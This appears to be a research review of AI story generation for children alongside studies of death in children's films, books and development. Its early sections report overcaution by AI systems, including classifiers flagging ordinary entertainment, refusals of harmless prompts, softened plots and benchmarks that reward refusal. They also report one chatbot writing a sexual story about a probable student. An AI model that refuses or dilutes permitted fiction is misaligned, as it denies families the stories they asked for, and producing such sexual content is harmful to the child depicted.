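Both this audit and *PG-STORY* are now mainly of historical interest. OpenAI replaced the moderation model within weeks of the audit. Mahomed and colleagues saw major changes in early tests of the new version and could no longer run the old one. The audit shows that a safety classifier can treat mainstream entertainment as a violation, but its 69% figure can't be assumed to hold for ChatGPT in 2026.

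### How often do newer models refuse?

No audit from 2025 or 2026 seems to have repeated either test with current models and children's stories, but newer research measures refusals of harmless requests more carefully. In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) tested how often 21 models with public weights refused harmless prompts and how often they gave unsafe replies to harmful ones. One of the test sets, OR-Bench, contains harmless requests that look dangerous, as "write a story where a dog dies" might.

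How often a model refused harmless prompts was almost unrelated to how often it gave unsafe replies to harmful ones (*r* = −0.03). Llama-3-8B refused 11% of the harmless prompts and gave unsafe replies to 0.3% of the harmful ones, while Qwen-2.5-7B refused only 0.8% and gave unsafe replies to 0.16%. Airavata-7B refused 41% of the harmless prompts and still gave unsafe replies to 12% of the harmful ones.

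Some models distinguish harmful from harmless requests much better than others, so the usual trade-off between overblocking and underblocking doesn't always hold when comparing models. A company therefore can't cite an overcautious model's refusals alone as evidence that it is safe. The percentages in this audit don't apply to story apps, because the models were fairly small or old and the prompts didn't ask for fiction.

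*StoryScope* (Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues, 2026) provides the best recent figure on how often AI models refuse to write fiction. The study used an AI model to infer a writing prompt from each of 10,272 published short stories, then gave the prompts to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5. The models refused 24 of more than 51,000 requests, or about one in 2,100.

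Published short fiction contains plenty of death, violence and misery, so the result is good evidence that models of early 2026 do not routinely refuse difficult themes. But the model that wrote the prompts may have toned down some of the premises, and the researchers used the models directly, not through a teenager's account or a children's app. A request that mentions a seven-year-old could get a different response. Even so, most of the restriction probably takes forms other than refusal.

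### Happier plots and tidier endings

Tian, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Capable of Generating Human-Level Narratives?*, compared the plots that people and GPT-4 write. They collected 819 synopses of recent films, disguised the names, and had GPT-4 write its own synopsis from each film's title, opening situation and genre. Annotators with a background in English or story analysis then classified 440 of the human and AI synopses by how the main character's fortunes change.

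| Course of the main character's fortunes | Human synopses | GPT-4 synopses |
|---|---|---|
| Gradual fall | 14.6% | 1.3% |
| Fall, rise and final fall | 9.3% | 1.7% |
| Gradual rise | 4.4% | 13.0% |

Almost a quarter of the human synopses followed one of the two falling patterns, compared with 3% of GPT-4's. More than half of GPT-4's had the same shape, in which a character gets into trouble and then gets out of it. (The annotators reached a kappa of 0.62 on these patterns. They had training and a better-defined question, which may explain why they agreed so much more than the workers who judged whether fairy tales were safe.)

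GPT-4 also placed the major setback and the climax earlier than human writers did. Tian and colleagues noticed that it often introduced these events briefly and resolved them quickly, which made the stories flatter. This resembles the version of the dog story in which the dog dies in one sentence and a puppy arrives in the next.

The researchers suggest that training on human feedback may push models towards positive replies, but they did not test this explanation. Their other experiments show that the happy plots are at least partly a default that can be changed. Having models plan with story arcs in mind increased plot variety by 45%, and planning with turning points improved suspense and engagement by 40%. A parent who explicitly asks for a sad ending may therefore be more likely to get one than a parent who asks only for a story about an old dog.

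In the main comparison, GPT-4 was free to choose its endings and was not asked for a tragedy. The table therefore shows a preference for happy plots, but it doesn't measure how often the model would soften a sad story when asked to write one.

Later studies found similar habits in other models. *CASPER in the Machine* (Brei, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) compared 200 stories from a Reddit writing forum with 4,400 AI stories on matching prompts. Most of the human stories left something about the main character unresolved, while most of the AI stories settled everything by the end. The researchers conclude that the models "play it safe". Larger models did this about as much as smaller ones. But all eight models were fairly old, including GPT-4o-mini and several versions of Llama, and the researchers used another AI model to classify the characters.

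Russell and colleagues tested much newer models on longer stories, of about 5,000 words each, and still found tidy plots with a single thread. The AI stories were more explicit about their themes and more often resolved the plot through the main character's choice. Human writers made those choices more morally ambiguous. These findings don't measure sadness directly, but they could matter a great deal for a story about death. When a dog dies of old age, no choice by the main character can solve the problem. If a child wanted a story about missing the dog, a model with these tendencies might instead have the main character plant a tree and then explain that love never dies.

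All three studies are about fiction for general readers. Human authors also write morals and happy endings into children's stories, so the gap between human and AI stories may be smaller there.

### Comparisons with children's books

Few studies compare AI stories directly with children's books, and those that do mostly measure something other than difficult themes. In *Trustworthiness of Children Stories Generated by Large Language Models*, Bhandari and Brennan (2023) compared stories from three early models with 122 old children's stories and 10 modern ones. They used Detoxify, a program that scores text for insults, threats, obscenity and similar language. The old stories scored as more toxic than the modern ones, and when models continued the opening of an old story, they picked up its language. Ten modern stories are too few for a firm conclusion, and a toxicity score can't show whether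 a character dies.

Researchers still use toxicity scores to judge whether stories are safe. In *Children's English Reading Story Generation via Supervised Fine-Tuning of Compact LLMs*, Shen, Gilda and colleagues (2026) trained small models to write stories for children who are learning to read. They reported "almost no discernible safety issues" and based this on toxicity scores close to zero. In one version of the training, they also weighted each example story according to a reward, a fifth of which came from a low toxicity score.

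Detoxify is poor at finding frightening content. When Tsai and colleagues tested it, it caught only 23.5% of the texts they had labelled as violent or scary, compared with 66% of those with profanity. A near-zero score is therefore good evidence that a story for six-year-olds contains no swearing, but a terrifying story and one stripped of all conflict would get much the same score.

*The AI Story Problem*, an essay from the literacy organisation TextProject, gives a small example. Its writer asked an AI system for a story about Hurricane Katrina for fourth graders (about nine or ten years old) who weren't strong readers. In the story, a boy called Marcus leaves New Orleans with his parents and his stuffed bear before the storm arrives. He loses his house and watches the destruction on television, but nobody gets hurt.

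The writer also asked for a factual text on the same subject, which was harsher. It describes water rising up to 20 feet in many neighbourhoods and people climbing onto roofs to escape. The system could evidently present danger to children of this age, but it kept the danger away from its fictional child. TextProject contrasts Marcus's story with *Ninth Ward*, Jewell Parker Rhodes's novel about surviving the hurricane, and finds that it lacks the novel's depth. This is a single example, and a text of little more than a hundred words could hardly match a novel. But it shows why softening is hard to count. Marcus's story includes a hurricane, a loss and a frightened child, so a checklist of themes would not detect the softening.

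### How child-safety tests score a refusal

Developers can test whether a model is suitable for children with a benchmark, a fixed set of prompts with a scoring method. Several benchmarks now focus on children. Their prompts are mostly questions and risky requests, but how they score refusals could affect how developers treat stories.

*MinorBench* (Khoo, Chua and Shong, 2025) contains 299 questions that children might ask about danger, sex, profanity, hate, self-harm and substance use, some of them based on real pupils' chat logs. These logs contain good reasons for strictness. For example, one pupil asked for a sexual story about a person who was probably another student, and the chatbot wrote it. The benchmark records each reply as either a refusal or "unsafe compliance", and a higher refusal rate counts as better.

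This scoring suits a request for instructions to hurt someone. It works less well for some other questions, such as what to do about a broken electric socket, or whether it matters that a friend called the child a sissy. A good adult would tell the child to leave the socket alone and fetch someone, or would ask what had happened with the friend. The scoring has only two labels, so these replies would have to count as either refusals or unsafe.

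*Safe-Child-LLM* (Jiao, Murali and colleagues, 2025) uses a finer scale for its 200 prompts, half for ages 7 to 12 and half for ages 13 to 17. The best score, 0, goes to a strong refusal that includes an explanation or recommends something safer. A bare refusal gets 1, an evasive reply 2, partial compliance 3, full compliance 4, and encouragement of the harm 5. This rewards a model for helping the child while declining the request. But the scale treats every request as harmful, so it has no label for a harmless request that deserves a full answer. Jiao and colleagues warn that safety measures often make models refuse benign questions, a problem their benchmark can't detect.

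*SproutBench* (Xing, Wei and colleagues, 2025) includes fiction as a risk. It has 1,283 prompts, of which 71 are for ages 7 to 12 under the heading "Fictional Identity or Scenarios", because children may use an invented situation to get around a model's limits. Some children do this, but a developer who relied on this benchmark alone would see pretending only as an attempt at evasion, when for a nine-year-old it is usually play.

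*The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (Arif, Borah and Mihalcea, 2026) presents KIDBench, which uses 500 prompts suited to children aged 7 to 11, including a category of harmless questions. Another AI model scores each reply from 1 to 5 on six qualities, among them safety, suitability for the child's age, emotional support and whether the reply directs the child to an appropriate adult when necessary. A refusal can therefore score badly if it doesn't tell a frightened child where to find help.

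In the self-harm category, 83.8% of replies were refusals without adequate guidance, which MinorBench would count as successes. The prompts behind this figure gave no sign that a child was asking, so the models may have been responding as they would to an adult. The researchers also chose a judge that gave lower average scores than all six alternatives, so a more lenient one might have found fewer failures.

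An instruction stating that the user was 7 to 11 years old raised the models' scores by an average of 1.67 points on the five-point scale, while hints in the child's wording raised them by 0.89. This suggests that a children's app should tell the model the reader's age, even if the model could guess it. It is unknown whether the same instruction would improve a story about a dead dog. The model might use simpler language and describe the burial in a way a seven-year-old could follow, or it might avoid the death by having the dog recover.

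None of these benchmarks measures the overblocking of children's fiction, and developers don't seem to have another that does. *CAREBench* (2026), which tests for early signs of dangers such as grooming, compares child-safety benchmarks on five features, none of which is the refusal of harmless requests. KORA, which simulates conversations with children, is also organised around risks. General tests of overblocking, such as the one Al Hasan and Biswas used, do not cover children's stories.

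The methods to build such a benchmark already exist. XSTest, another set that Al Hasan and Biswas used, pairs safe prompts with unsafe ones of similar structure. A version for stories could pair a request for a dog that dies of old age with one for a villain who poisons a dog and explains the dose. It would have to score the finished story as well as any refusal, recording whether the dog still dies and how soon the plot moves on. Deciding which stories are harmless, and for children of what age, would be harder. *PG-STORY*'s workers had to make that decision for five sentences at a time, and they agreed only slightly more often than chance.

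## How common are death, fear and conflict in the stories children already have?

In the stories American children watch and hear, somebody dies in about three-quarters of the most popular animated films, but in only 3% of the well-known picture books that one group of researchers checked. Researchers have counted fear and conflict much less thoroughly than death, though aggression is common in the stories young children make up themselves.

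### Deaths in animated films

Many researchers who study death on screen choose only films in which somebody dies, so their samples can show how films present death but not how common it is. For *Capturing death in animated films* (2021), Bridgewater, Menendez and Rosengren took the ten highest-grossing American animated films of each decade from the 1970s to the 2010s, whatever their plots, provided they were rated G or PG (the two mildest American film ratings). They dropped one film, *Wizards*, because of its violence, bad language and real footage from Nazi Germany.

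Of the remaining 49 films, 37 (76%) contained at least one death. In 28 of them, a death was central to the plot, as Mufasa's is in *The Lion King*. About a third of the 118 death scenes were implicit: a character disappears and the viewer has to assume they died. Most of the characters who died were minor, but the researchers defined "minor" by screen time, so the term can include a hero's mother who dies in the opening minutes.

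Children watch these films. In the same researchers' online survey of parents with children aged 3 to 10, at least seven in ten said their child had seen *Finding Nemo*, in which a barracuda eats Nemo's mother. But the sample of box-office hits leaves out television, including the short, mild programmes made for preschoolers, so 76% is probably too high for everything a four-year-old watches.

A better-known study compared children's films with adult ones. Colman, Kingsbury and colleagues (2014), in *Cartoons kill*, timed the first on-screen death of an important character, which could be a main character, a friend or relative of one, or the chief villain. Such a death occurred in two-thirds of 45 popular animated films and half of 90 popular adult dramas from the same years. The researchers also calculated a hazard ratio, which takes into account how early the death comes:

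hazard ratio = *h*₁(*t*) / *h*₂(*t*)

Among films in which no important character had yet died, an animated film was about two and a half times as likely as a drama to have its first such death at any given minute (hazard ratio 2.52, 95% confidence interval 1.30 to 4.90). For murders the ratio was 2.78, but the interval ran from 1.02 to 7.58, so the true difference could be very small.

The study was partly a joke. It appeared in the Christmas issue of the *BMJ*, a medical journal, according to the University of Ottawa's press release *How cartoons kill* (2014), and the researchers listed the setting as their own televisions, "with and without popcorn". The data were real, but they don't show that cartoons contain more death than adult films. Colman and colleagues excluded action and adventure films from the adult group because children often watch them too, which probably removed many of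 the films with the most deaths. They also stopped counting at the first death in each film. *This is the End* cites an earlier analysis of 65 leading American films from 1980 to 1994, which found 857 death-related scenes, or about 13 per film. That total includes threats and conversations about death, so it isn't comparable with Bridgewater and colleagues' 118 scenes, but adult films may well have more deaths overall.

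Dead parents are less common than Disney's reputation suggests. *Loss of a Parent in Disney and Pixar Films* (Sgier, Tyebally Fang and colleagues, 2024) covers 75 films released between 1937 and 2022. A young character loses a parent during the story in 13 of them, or 17%. The count excludes orphans who mention only in passing that a parent died earlier.

Disney may have come to present death more gently. Cox, Garrett and Graham (2005) analysed ten Disney films, and Graham, Yuhas and Roman (2018) applied the same categories to eight newer films by Disney and Pixar. Both groups chose films because they contained a death.

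| | Ten films, 1937 to 1999 | Eight films, 2003 to 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Death scenes | 23 | 10 |
| The viewer sees the death or the body | 48% | 20% |
| Somebody causes the death on purpose | 70% | 30% |
| Other characters react with sadness or anger | 48% | 70% |

The newer Disney films still include death, but they hide more of the deaths, and their characters grieve more often. With only ten newer scenes, each scene accounts for ten percentage points, so the trend is uncertain.

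### Picture books

Gutiérrez and colleagues examined 198 American children's favourites and winners of the Caldecott Medal, a prize for picture-book illustration, and found a death in only six, according to Bridgewater and colleagues. These books are a small part of what publishers produce, but many families own them. A bedtime story for a four-year-old is more like a picture book than like *The Lion King*, so a developer who kept death out of stories for that age would be following American custom.

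The custom of keeping death away from children may be fairly recent. Miller, Rosengren and Gutiérrez (2020) describe the historian Philippe Ariès's argument that Americans adopted it around the start of the twentieth century. Before that, young children commonly joined the family at a deathbed. Miller and colleagues also mention a study of upper-middle-class families in Washington, DC, in which only 30% of parents let their children take part in research about death. In Mexico, by contrast, parents talk openly about death and involve children in its rituals, according to Bridgewater and colleagues.

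Graham and colleagues cite a finding that twice as many American parents tried to shield their children from death in films as in books, partly because a book is easier to change. A parent reading aloud can skip a page or invent a new ending, softening the story for a child they know.

Accounts differ on how common death was in older children's books. The Slap Happy Larry blog post *Death in Children's Literature* describes death as common in nineteenth-century children's fiction and almost absent in the first half of the twentieth. A Durham University thesis, *An exploration of Death in Children's Books 1890-2010*, compares three periods and reports direct treatments of death throughout. They could both be right if death became rarer in the early twentieth century but didn't disappear.

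Researchers have looked more closely at picture books that are specifically about death. Poling and Hupp (2008) looked for biological facts (for example, that death is irreversible and comes to everyone), customs and beliefs such as funerals and heaven, and emotions such as sadness, anger and guilt. In *A Content Analysis of Children's Literature on Death and Dying*, Manternach and Domnick (2024) applied similar categories to 40 books published since 2014. They found emotional responses in 18 books, biological facts in 10 and customs or beliefs in 8.

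Even these books sometimes avoid the word "dead". Uppsala University's *Death and grief in Swedish children's books* (2024) describes a study of 62 books about death, of which about two-thirds used the word. The others relied on phrases such as "fell asleep". Because the study covered only books about death, it doesn't show how many Swedish children's books include a death.

### The stories children tell

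Evelyn Pitcher and Ernst Prelinger collected 360 stories from 137 children aged two to five for *Children Tell Stories* (1963). Aggression, death and hurt were each common enough to have their own category. The children were an unusual group, from two-parent professional families and exclusive private nurseries. *Fantasy in stories spontaneously told by two relatively privileged groups of preschoolers* reports a 1964 repeat of the study in Portland, Oregon, with 60 stories from 30 much poorer three- and four-year-olds. The results suggest that the poorer children more often used the group of themes that includes aggression and death, but the difference could not be properly tested because of how Pitcher and Prelinger had reported their figures.

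The folklorist and psychologist Brian Sutton-Smith sorted children's stories by how the characters deal with a threat. In the simplest kind, a monster arrives and nobody does anything. In the second, somebody resists and fails. In others, somebody escapes or changes the situation so completely that the threat can't return. Younger children tended to tell the first two kinds, so a small child's own story may well end with the monster winning. Penn Press' *Positive Transformation*, a selection from Sutton-Smith's *The Folkstories of Children* (1981), includes a happier story by a ten-year-old called Martin, in which a girl's mother worries that an alligator will bite and the alligator visits to promise that he won't. The collection drew on 350 children, but a publisher's selection can't show how typical Martin's ending is.

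In *Monsters vs. superheroes*, Burton (2009) analysed the largest of these collections, more than 1,100 stories that 239 preschool children had dictated to adults. Boys' stories had twice as many aggressive acts as girls' and more often included fighting, weapons and killing, while characters were captured more often in girls' stories. For the 75 children with behavioural data, Burton found no significant link between aggression in their stories and in their behaviour.

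*Significance of violence in stories of young children*, by McCarley, Johnson and colleagues, compared the stories of 72 five-year-olds with their mothers' reports and also found no significant link in the full sample. A modest correlation with aggressive behaviour (*r* = 0.27) appeared only after the researchers removed the Hispanic children's data. That correlation would account for about 7% of the variation in aggression (0.27² ≈ 0.07), and it is weak evidence because it depends on dropping part of a small sample.

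A violent story can still reflect something that has happened to a child. *L.A. Stories* found that preschoolers directly affected by the 1992 Los Angeles riots told more aggressive stories than a comparison group. A teacher might reasonably ask such a child about a story full of fires and fighting. But an app that treated every violent request as a warning sign would flag many ordinary four-year-olds.

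### How adults have revised the old tales

According to The New York Review of Books, the Brothers Grimm wanted to recover Germany's cultural heritage through their tales, and pleasing children was a by-product. Between the first edition in 1812 and the last in 1857, Wilhelm Grimm rewrote many of the tales, partly to make them more suitable for families.

"Snow White" shows what he thought needed changing. In 1812, the queen who wishes for a daughter as white as snow later orders a huntsman to kill her. From the second edition of 1819, the mother dies when the child is born, and the queen who orders the killing is a stepmother. The revision protects the idea of a loving mother by adding a death. It keeps the violence of the first version, in which the queen eats what she believes are the girl's lungs and liver and finally has to dance in red-hot iron shoes until she dies.

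Other changes followed the same priorities. The Grimms cut Rapunzel's innocent remark that her clothes have become too tight, which reveals her pregnancy. They also cut a story in which children play at being butchers and one kills another. But they made "Cinderella" crueller in 1819 by adding the birds that peck out the stepsisters' eyes.

Later adaptations softened the tales further. Disney's 1937 *Snow White* omits the cannibal meal and the iron shoes. The queen still dies, but she falls from a cliff after a lightning strike, so none of the heroes has to kill her. Charles Perrault's 1697 version of "Little Red Riding Hood" ends when the wolf eats the girl. The Grimms had a huntsman cut her and her grandmother out of the wolf alive. In many modern picture books, the wolf is still a threat, but the grandmother hides in a cupboard and nobody is eaten.

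### Two modern classics

E. B. White's *Charlotte's Web* (1952) begins with a farmer on his way to kill a newborn pig with an axe. His daughter saves the pig, Wilbur, who later learns that he is to be slaughtered anyway. Charlotte, a spider, writes words in her web that make him too famous to kill, and then dies after laying her eggs. PLATO's *Helping Your Children*, a guide to talking about death, describes her as practical and matter-of-fact about dying. Wilbur can't save her, but he repays her by carrying her eggs home and looking after her young, and he would have much less to do for her if she recovered.

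The book was a Newbery Honor title, a runner-up for the main American prize for children's writing. The Horn Book's *What Makes a Good Picture Book About Loss?* places it at the start of a tradition of sad novels for readers aged about 8 to 12.

A count of deaths would miss Maurice Sendak's *Where the Wild Things Are* (1963), because nobody dies in it. Max threatens to eat his mother, who sends him to bed without supper. He sails away to an island of monsters, becomes their king, grows lonely and comes home to find his supper waiting, still hot. Max's anger starts the journey, and the monsters give him something to master.

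Maurice Sendak's *Where the Wild Things Are* won the Caldecott Medal, but some adults thought its pictures would frighten children. The psychologist Bruno Bettelheim, who later defended frightening fairy tales, criticised the book in 1969 without having read it. He objected less to the monsters than to the mother withholding food.

### The argument from tradition

These counts support a limited argument against banning themes outright. A filter that rejected every story with a death would reject 37 of the 49 hit films in Bridgewater and colleagues' sample. Most parents would probably be surprised that it rejected *Finding Nemo*.

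But a theme can be traditional and still be bad for children. Ticket sales depend on what families will pay for, and prizes depend on what adult judges admire. Tradition has also preserved stories that few parents would now want. In "The Jew Among Thorns," which the Grimms kept through the final edition of their collection, a servant torments a Jewish man, who is hanged at the end.

The fact that generations of children watched Bambi's mother die and seemed to turn out fine is weak evidence that such scenes are harmless. Some of them may have slept badly for months, and when almost every child has seen such films, researchers have few unexposed children to compare them with. Colman and colleagues thought an animated death might leave a child with lasting fears, or might help a child understand grief if the film handled it well. When they wrote in 2014, nobody had studied the effects.

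## What do children understand about death, and what do stories about it teach?

Most seven-year-olds know that a dead dog won't come back and that its body no longer feels hungry or cold. Many four-year-olds know only part of this. Psychologists have interviewed children about death for decades but have run very few experiments on whether stories help children understand it.

### What there is to understand

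Jean Piaget, an early researcher on children's thinking, believed that children couldn't understand death until about age ten, according to the Child & Family Blog's *How Do Young Children Make Sense of Death?* (2020). He thought they first had to learn how the body works. Researchers now divide the concept of death into components that children learn at different ages. The ages below come from earlier studies summarised in *Children's and adults' understanding of death* (Panagiotaki, Hopkins and colleagues, 2018).

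| Component | Meaning | Usual age | What a younger child might think about a dead dog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irreversibility | The dead can't come back to life | About 5 | He will be home by the weekend |
| End of function | Body and mind stop working | 6 to 7 | He needs food in his grave |
| Universality | Every living thing dies | 6 to 7 | Other dogs die, but not ours |
| Causation | Death happens because the body breaks down | 8 to 10 for human deaths | He died because I was cross with him |

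Children tend to realise that the body stops working before they realise that thoughts and feelings stop too. In *Children's understanding of death*, Speece and Brent (1984) reviewed earlier research on irreversibility, end of function and universality. They concluded that most healthy children in modern urban-industrial societies grasp all three between the ages of 5 and 7. They didn't include causation, which children usually learn last. Both reviews put an understanding of permanence well before age nine, the age AACAP gives parents.

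Some of this knowledge appears even earlier. Barrett and Behne (2005) asked 3- to 5-year-olds in Germany and among the Shuar, an Indigenous people of the Ecuadorian Amazon, about sleeping and dead animals and people. By four, children in both groups understood that the dead, unlike sleepers, can no longer act. But children who understand this may still hope that a dead person will return. Children aged 4 to 7 sometimes draw attempts to bring a person back to life, according to Zero to Three's *Discussing Death with Young Children*.

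A loss can be harder for a child who doesn't understand one component of death. Schonfeld and Kappelman (1992), in *Teaching the Toughest Lesson*, describe a boy of about seven who believed that his going to camp that day had caused his brother's death from sudden infant death syndrome. They also met three bereaved fourth graders, aged about nine or ten, who had nightmares that a parent or guardian was buried alive. Explaining that the dead feel nothing reduced their fear. These are anecdotes from two people who wanted schools to teach the subject, but they show why a story that is vague about how somebody died might leave a child blaming himself.

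### Biology and heaven together

Children can hold both biological and religious ideas about death as they grow up. Paul Harris and Marta Giménez (2005) told Spanish children of about 7 and 11 two stories about a grandparent's death, one with a secular setting and one with a religious one. They then asked whether various functions of the body and mind continued. The younger children mostly answered that everything had stopped and gave biological reasons. The older children more often answered that something continued and mentioned God, the soul or heaven, especially when asked about the mind or after hearing the religious story. The same child could give both kinds of answer, depending partly on the story's setting.

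Children's beliefs about what continues after death vary with where they grow up. Panagiotaki and colleagues describe research by Lane and others (2016) that compared religious American children with secular Chinese children aged 4 to 12. The Chinese children were much less likely to believe that the mind goes on after death. Among the Americans, the belief that functions continue was common at four, less common at six and more common again from seven.

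Panagiotaki and colleagues found a similar mixture in Britain, where they interviewed 93 children aged 4 to 11 and 43 adults. By ten, many of the children combined biological and supernatural ideas, particularly if their parents held religious or spiritual beliefs. The adults used the two separately, explaining death biologically and the afterlife supernaturally. Teenagers' beliefs also varied in *The Concept of Death in Midwestern Children and Youth*, for which McIntire, Angle and Struempler interviewed 598 Americans aged 5 to 18. Among those aged 13 to 16, 60% expected some spiritual continuation, 20% expected to remain aware when dead and 20% expected everything to stop.

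A twelve-year-old who pictures the dog in heaven may therefore still understand that its body has stopped working. Not every mention of an afterlife is a confusion that a story should correct. Children can also reinterpret a story that doesn't match their beliefs, and may take away a different message from the one intended. In *Exploring Children's Reactions In Understanding Of Death*, Lee and Hyun (2015) read picture books about death with four nine-year-olds in South Korea. When a book conflicted with the children's religious assumptions, they found various ways to make sense of it. The sample is too small to show how often this happens.

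### What parents tell children

For *Children's Understanding of Death* (2014), Rosengren, Miller and colleagues interviewed 101 children aged 3 to 6 and gave questionnaires to 71 parents, from middle-class European American families in a small Midwestern city. Many parents shielded their children from the subject of death because they thought them too young to understand or cope. Yet the six-year-olds understood that death is permanent, comes to everyone, stops the body from working and has a cause. They also talked about an afterlife, as some four-year-olds did.

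The monograph's comparison group was small (27 children and 17 parents) and Mexican American, so it can't show how children learn about death in Mexico, where parents are more open about it. According to the Child & Family Blog, children there take part in the Day of the Dead, when families honour dead relatives, and can combine its spiritual ideas with physical ones without seeing a contradiction. This makes it hard to argue that young children in general can't cope with the subject, although the Mexican children also had relatives and a ritual to help them.

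Talking openly about death may help children understand it. *Research on the development of the concept of death in children* studied 114 Chinese children aged 5 and 6 and their mothers. Children whose mothers talked more openly about death tended to better understand its universality and causation, and children who had experienced a death tended to better understand its irreversibility. But mothers may also talk more openly to a child who already asks good questions.

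Researchers disagree about whether parents underestimate what their children know about death. Callanan (2014), in *Diversity in Children's Understanding of Death*, a commentary on the Midwestern research, concludes that children may know more than their parents expect. Henrique Santos, a developmental psychologist, reports the opposite in the Center for Scholars & Storytellers' *More Than Entertainment*. He asked parents to predict how their own 4- to 6-year-olds would answer questions about death, and the parents predicted better answers than the children gave. Both could be true, since a parent may think a child is too young for a serious conversation and also assume the child knows obvious facts, such as that a buried dog can't breathe. Either belief gives the parent a reason not to explain death.

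### Do stories start conversations?

People recommend stories about death for at least three reasons: to get families talking, to improve children's understanding and to reduce their distress. The evidence is best for the first.

In Bridgewater and colleagues' survey, 91% of the 433 parents allowed their children to watch animated films in which somebody dies. Two-thirds of those parents always watched with the child. Of all the parents, 37% had been asked about a death in a film and 69% about death in general. Many of the film questions were only about the plot, such as what had happened to Mufasa, but others were about death itself. A six-year-old asked why a character had died, and then whether it hurts to die and "will I die".

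Films could start conversations about death, but parents could end them. When an eight-year-old asked whether a character had really died and whether the characters were coming back, the parent answered both times that it was a movie. About a quarter of parents had considered using films to talk about death, and 65% didn't correct the films' misconceptions. These figures depend on what parents remembered and chose to report.

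Direct observation suggests that films can prompt families to talk about death. In *Once Upon a Goodbye*, Santos and Menendez (2025) had 29 children aged 4 to 6 and their caregivers discuss a death in an animated film. Of the families, 93% talked about the death. Most mentioned feelings such as sadness, a third mentioned biology and 11% mentioned spiritual ideas. They may have talked more than they would have at home because they were taking part in research. In observations Santos describes for the Center for Scholars & Storytellers, only about a fifth of the conversation was about death, and families usually talked about the character's feelings rather than the child's.

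Picture books can have the same effect at school. St Mary's University's *Love and Loss*, a report on reading such books with primary pupils, describes children who were eager to discuss them. Overall, there is moderate evidence that a story can start a conversation about death, but not that the conversation will go far without an adult to keep it going, and a seven-year-old reading alone on a tablet may not have one.

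### Do stories improve understanding?

The most direct test of whether stories teach children about death was a 1998 experiment with 29 American families, each with a child aged 4 or 5. Researchers randomly assigned the families to a reading programme or a control group. Parents in the programme read books about death with their child and discussed them in 14 sessions over five weeks. The researchers then interviewed all the children and found no statistically significant difference between the two groups in their understanding of death.

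But the experiment was too small to rule out a useful effect. With two groups of about 14.5 children, the smallest difference that a standard test has an 80% chance of detecting, measured in standard deviations, is roughly:

*d* ≈ 2.8 × √(2 ÷ 14.5) ≈ 1.04

An improvement that large would move an average child above about 85% of the control group. Five weeks of bedtime reading could easily have a smaller benefit.

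Clark Schramm (1998), in *The Concept of Death Education on Children's Understanding of Death*, got a more encouraging result from a single session. She tested 38 second graders, whose average age was nearly eight, before and after a story and a group discussion. Their scores rose for both human and animal death. The study had no control group, so it is impossible to tell how much of the rise came from the story, the discussion or answering the same questions twice.

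Research on related subjects makes it plausible that children can learn about death from stories. An experiment by Slaughter and Lyons (2003), cited by Bridgewater and colleagues, found that teaching young children what the body needs to stay alive improves their understanding of death. Picture books can also teach difficult biology. Menendez, Richardson and colleagues (2024) had parents read their 5- to 8-year-olds a realistic book about viruses, a version in which the viruses behaved like animals, or a control book that showed only the visible side of illness. Children learned about equally well from the first two, and those who read about the animal-like viruses reported less fear of viruses. Talking animals may therefore interfere with a story's factual lesson less than one might expect. But a story in which a dead dog wakes up would contradict what the child needs to learn, that death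 is permanent.

Children's books about death may offer little to learn. In *Books Meant to Soothe Might Confuse*, Saide, Neuwirth and colleagues (2025) analysed 166 of them and judged most low in information. They often found features that might interfere with learning, but they did not test what children took from the books. Despite their magic, the popular films in Bridgewater and colleagues' sample usually showed death correctly as final (110 of 118 death scenes), and only two films treated it as sleep.

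Euphemisms worry clinicians in particular. Rakel Eklund, who worked on Uppsala University's study of Swedish books, warns that a child who reads that somebody "fell asleep" could become afraid of sleeping. The Coalition to Support Grieving Students' *Concepts of Death* (2020) similarly warns that a child told that someone has gone on "a long journey" may be angry that the person never calls. Both warnings are sensible, but neither comes from an experiment that compared euphemistic and plain versions of a story. Barrett and Behne's findings don't contradict them, because a four-year-old may know the difference between sleep and death and still not know which of them "fell asleep" means.

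The evidence that stories improve children's understanding of death is weak. It supports using clear wording more strongly than it supports any particular book or reading programme.

### Do stories reduce distress?

Part of the case for explaining death is that children who understand it better seem to fear it less. Slaughter and Griffiths (2007), in *Death Understanding and Fear of Death in Young Children*, interviewed 90 children aged 4 to 8 about what death is and how much it frightened them. Parents reported how anxious their children were in general. The researchers then used regression, which estimates how one measure varies with another while holding others constant. In simplified form:

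fear of death = *a* + *b*₁ × understanding + *b*₂ × age + *b*₃ × general anxiety + *error*

Among children of the same age and with the same general anxiety, those with a more mature understanding of death tended to be less afraid of it. Age alone therefore can't explain the link.

A link between understanding death and fearing it less doesn't show that explaining death makes children less afraid. A frightened child might avoid the subject and so learn less about it. Parents who talk calmly about death might also make their children both better informed and less fearful, and the calm might matter more than the facts. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to teach some randomly chosen children about death and then compare their fear with the other children's.

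*Effectiveness of Death Education on the Reduction of Children's Death Anxiety* (Nam and Jang, 1999) came closer to such a test. The researchers divided 60 South Korean nine-year-olds into two groups and gave one group a six-week programme of literature, role play and discussion. Death anxiety differed significantly between the groups afterwards, which the researchers interpreted as a benefit of the programme. It isn't clear whether they assigned the children at random, and the result doesn't show whether the books mattered or whether talking would have been enough.

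This is very weak evidence that a story by itself reduces distress about death. Studies of frightening media and of reading programmes for grieving children address different questions, because a child can understand death and still be scared by a film or miss a grandmother who has died.

### The dog at four, seven and eleven

No study has tested how children respond to different versions of a story about their own dead dog, so any advice has to combine what children usually understand about death at each age with what clinicians have seen.

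A story for a four-year-old about a dog's death should probably use the word "died". It could explain that the dog's body stopped working, that he can't feel cold or hungry and that he won't come back. "Put to sleep", the usual phrase for euthanizing a pet, is an especially bad choice for a child about to go to bed. The story doesn't need to describe the body. *How Young Children Deal with Death*, an advice article for parents from Neuroscience News, warns that graphic details may cause unnecessary fear, especially in younger children. An adult will usually be reading aloud and can answer questions.

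A four-year-old who is unsure whether death is permanent could take the softened version, in which the dog falls ill and gets better, as a reason to keep waiting for a dead pet or person to come back. The story is still realistic, since sick dogs often recover. Nobody has tested whether children respond to it by waiting, but the worry is more specific than the general fear that a story with a death in it will be too sad.

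At seven, the child probably knows that the dog is gone for good but may not know why he died. The story could give a simple cause, such as old age or a disease, and make clear that he didn't die because of anything the girl in it did or forgot to do. If the family believes in heaven, the dog can go there as long as the story also makes clear that he has died. Clear wording matters more at this age because many seven-year-olds can read the story alone, with nobody there to notice a misunderstanding.

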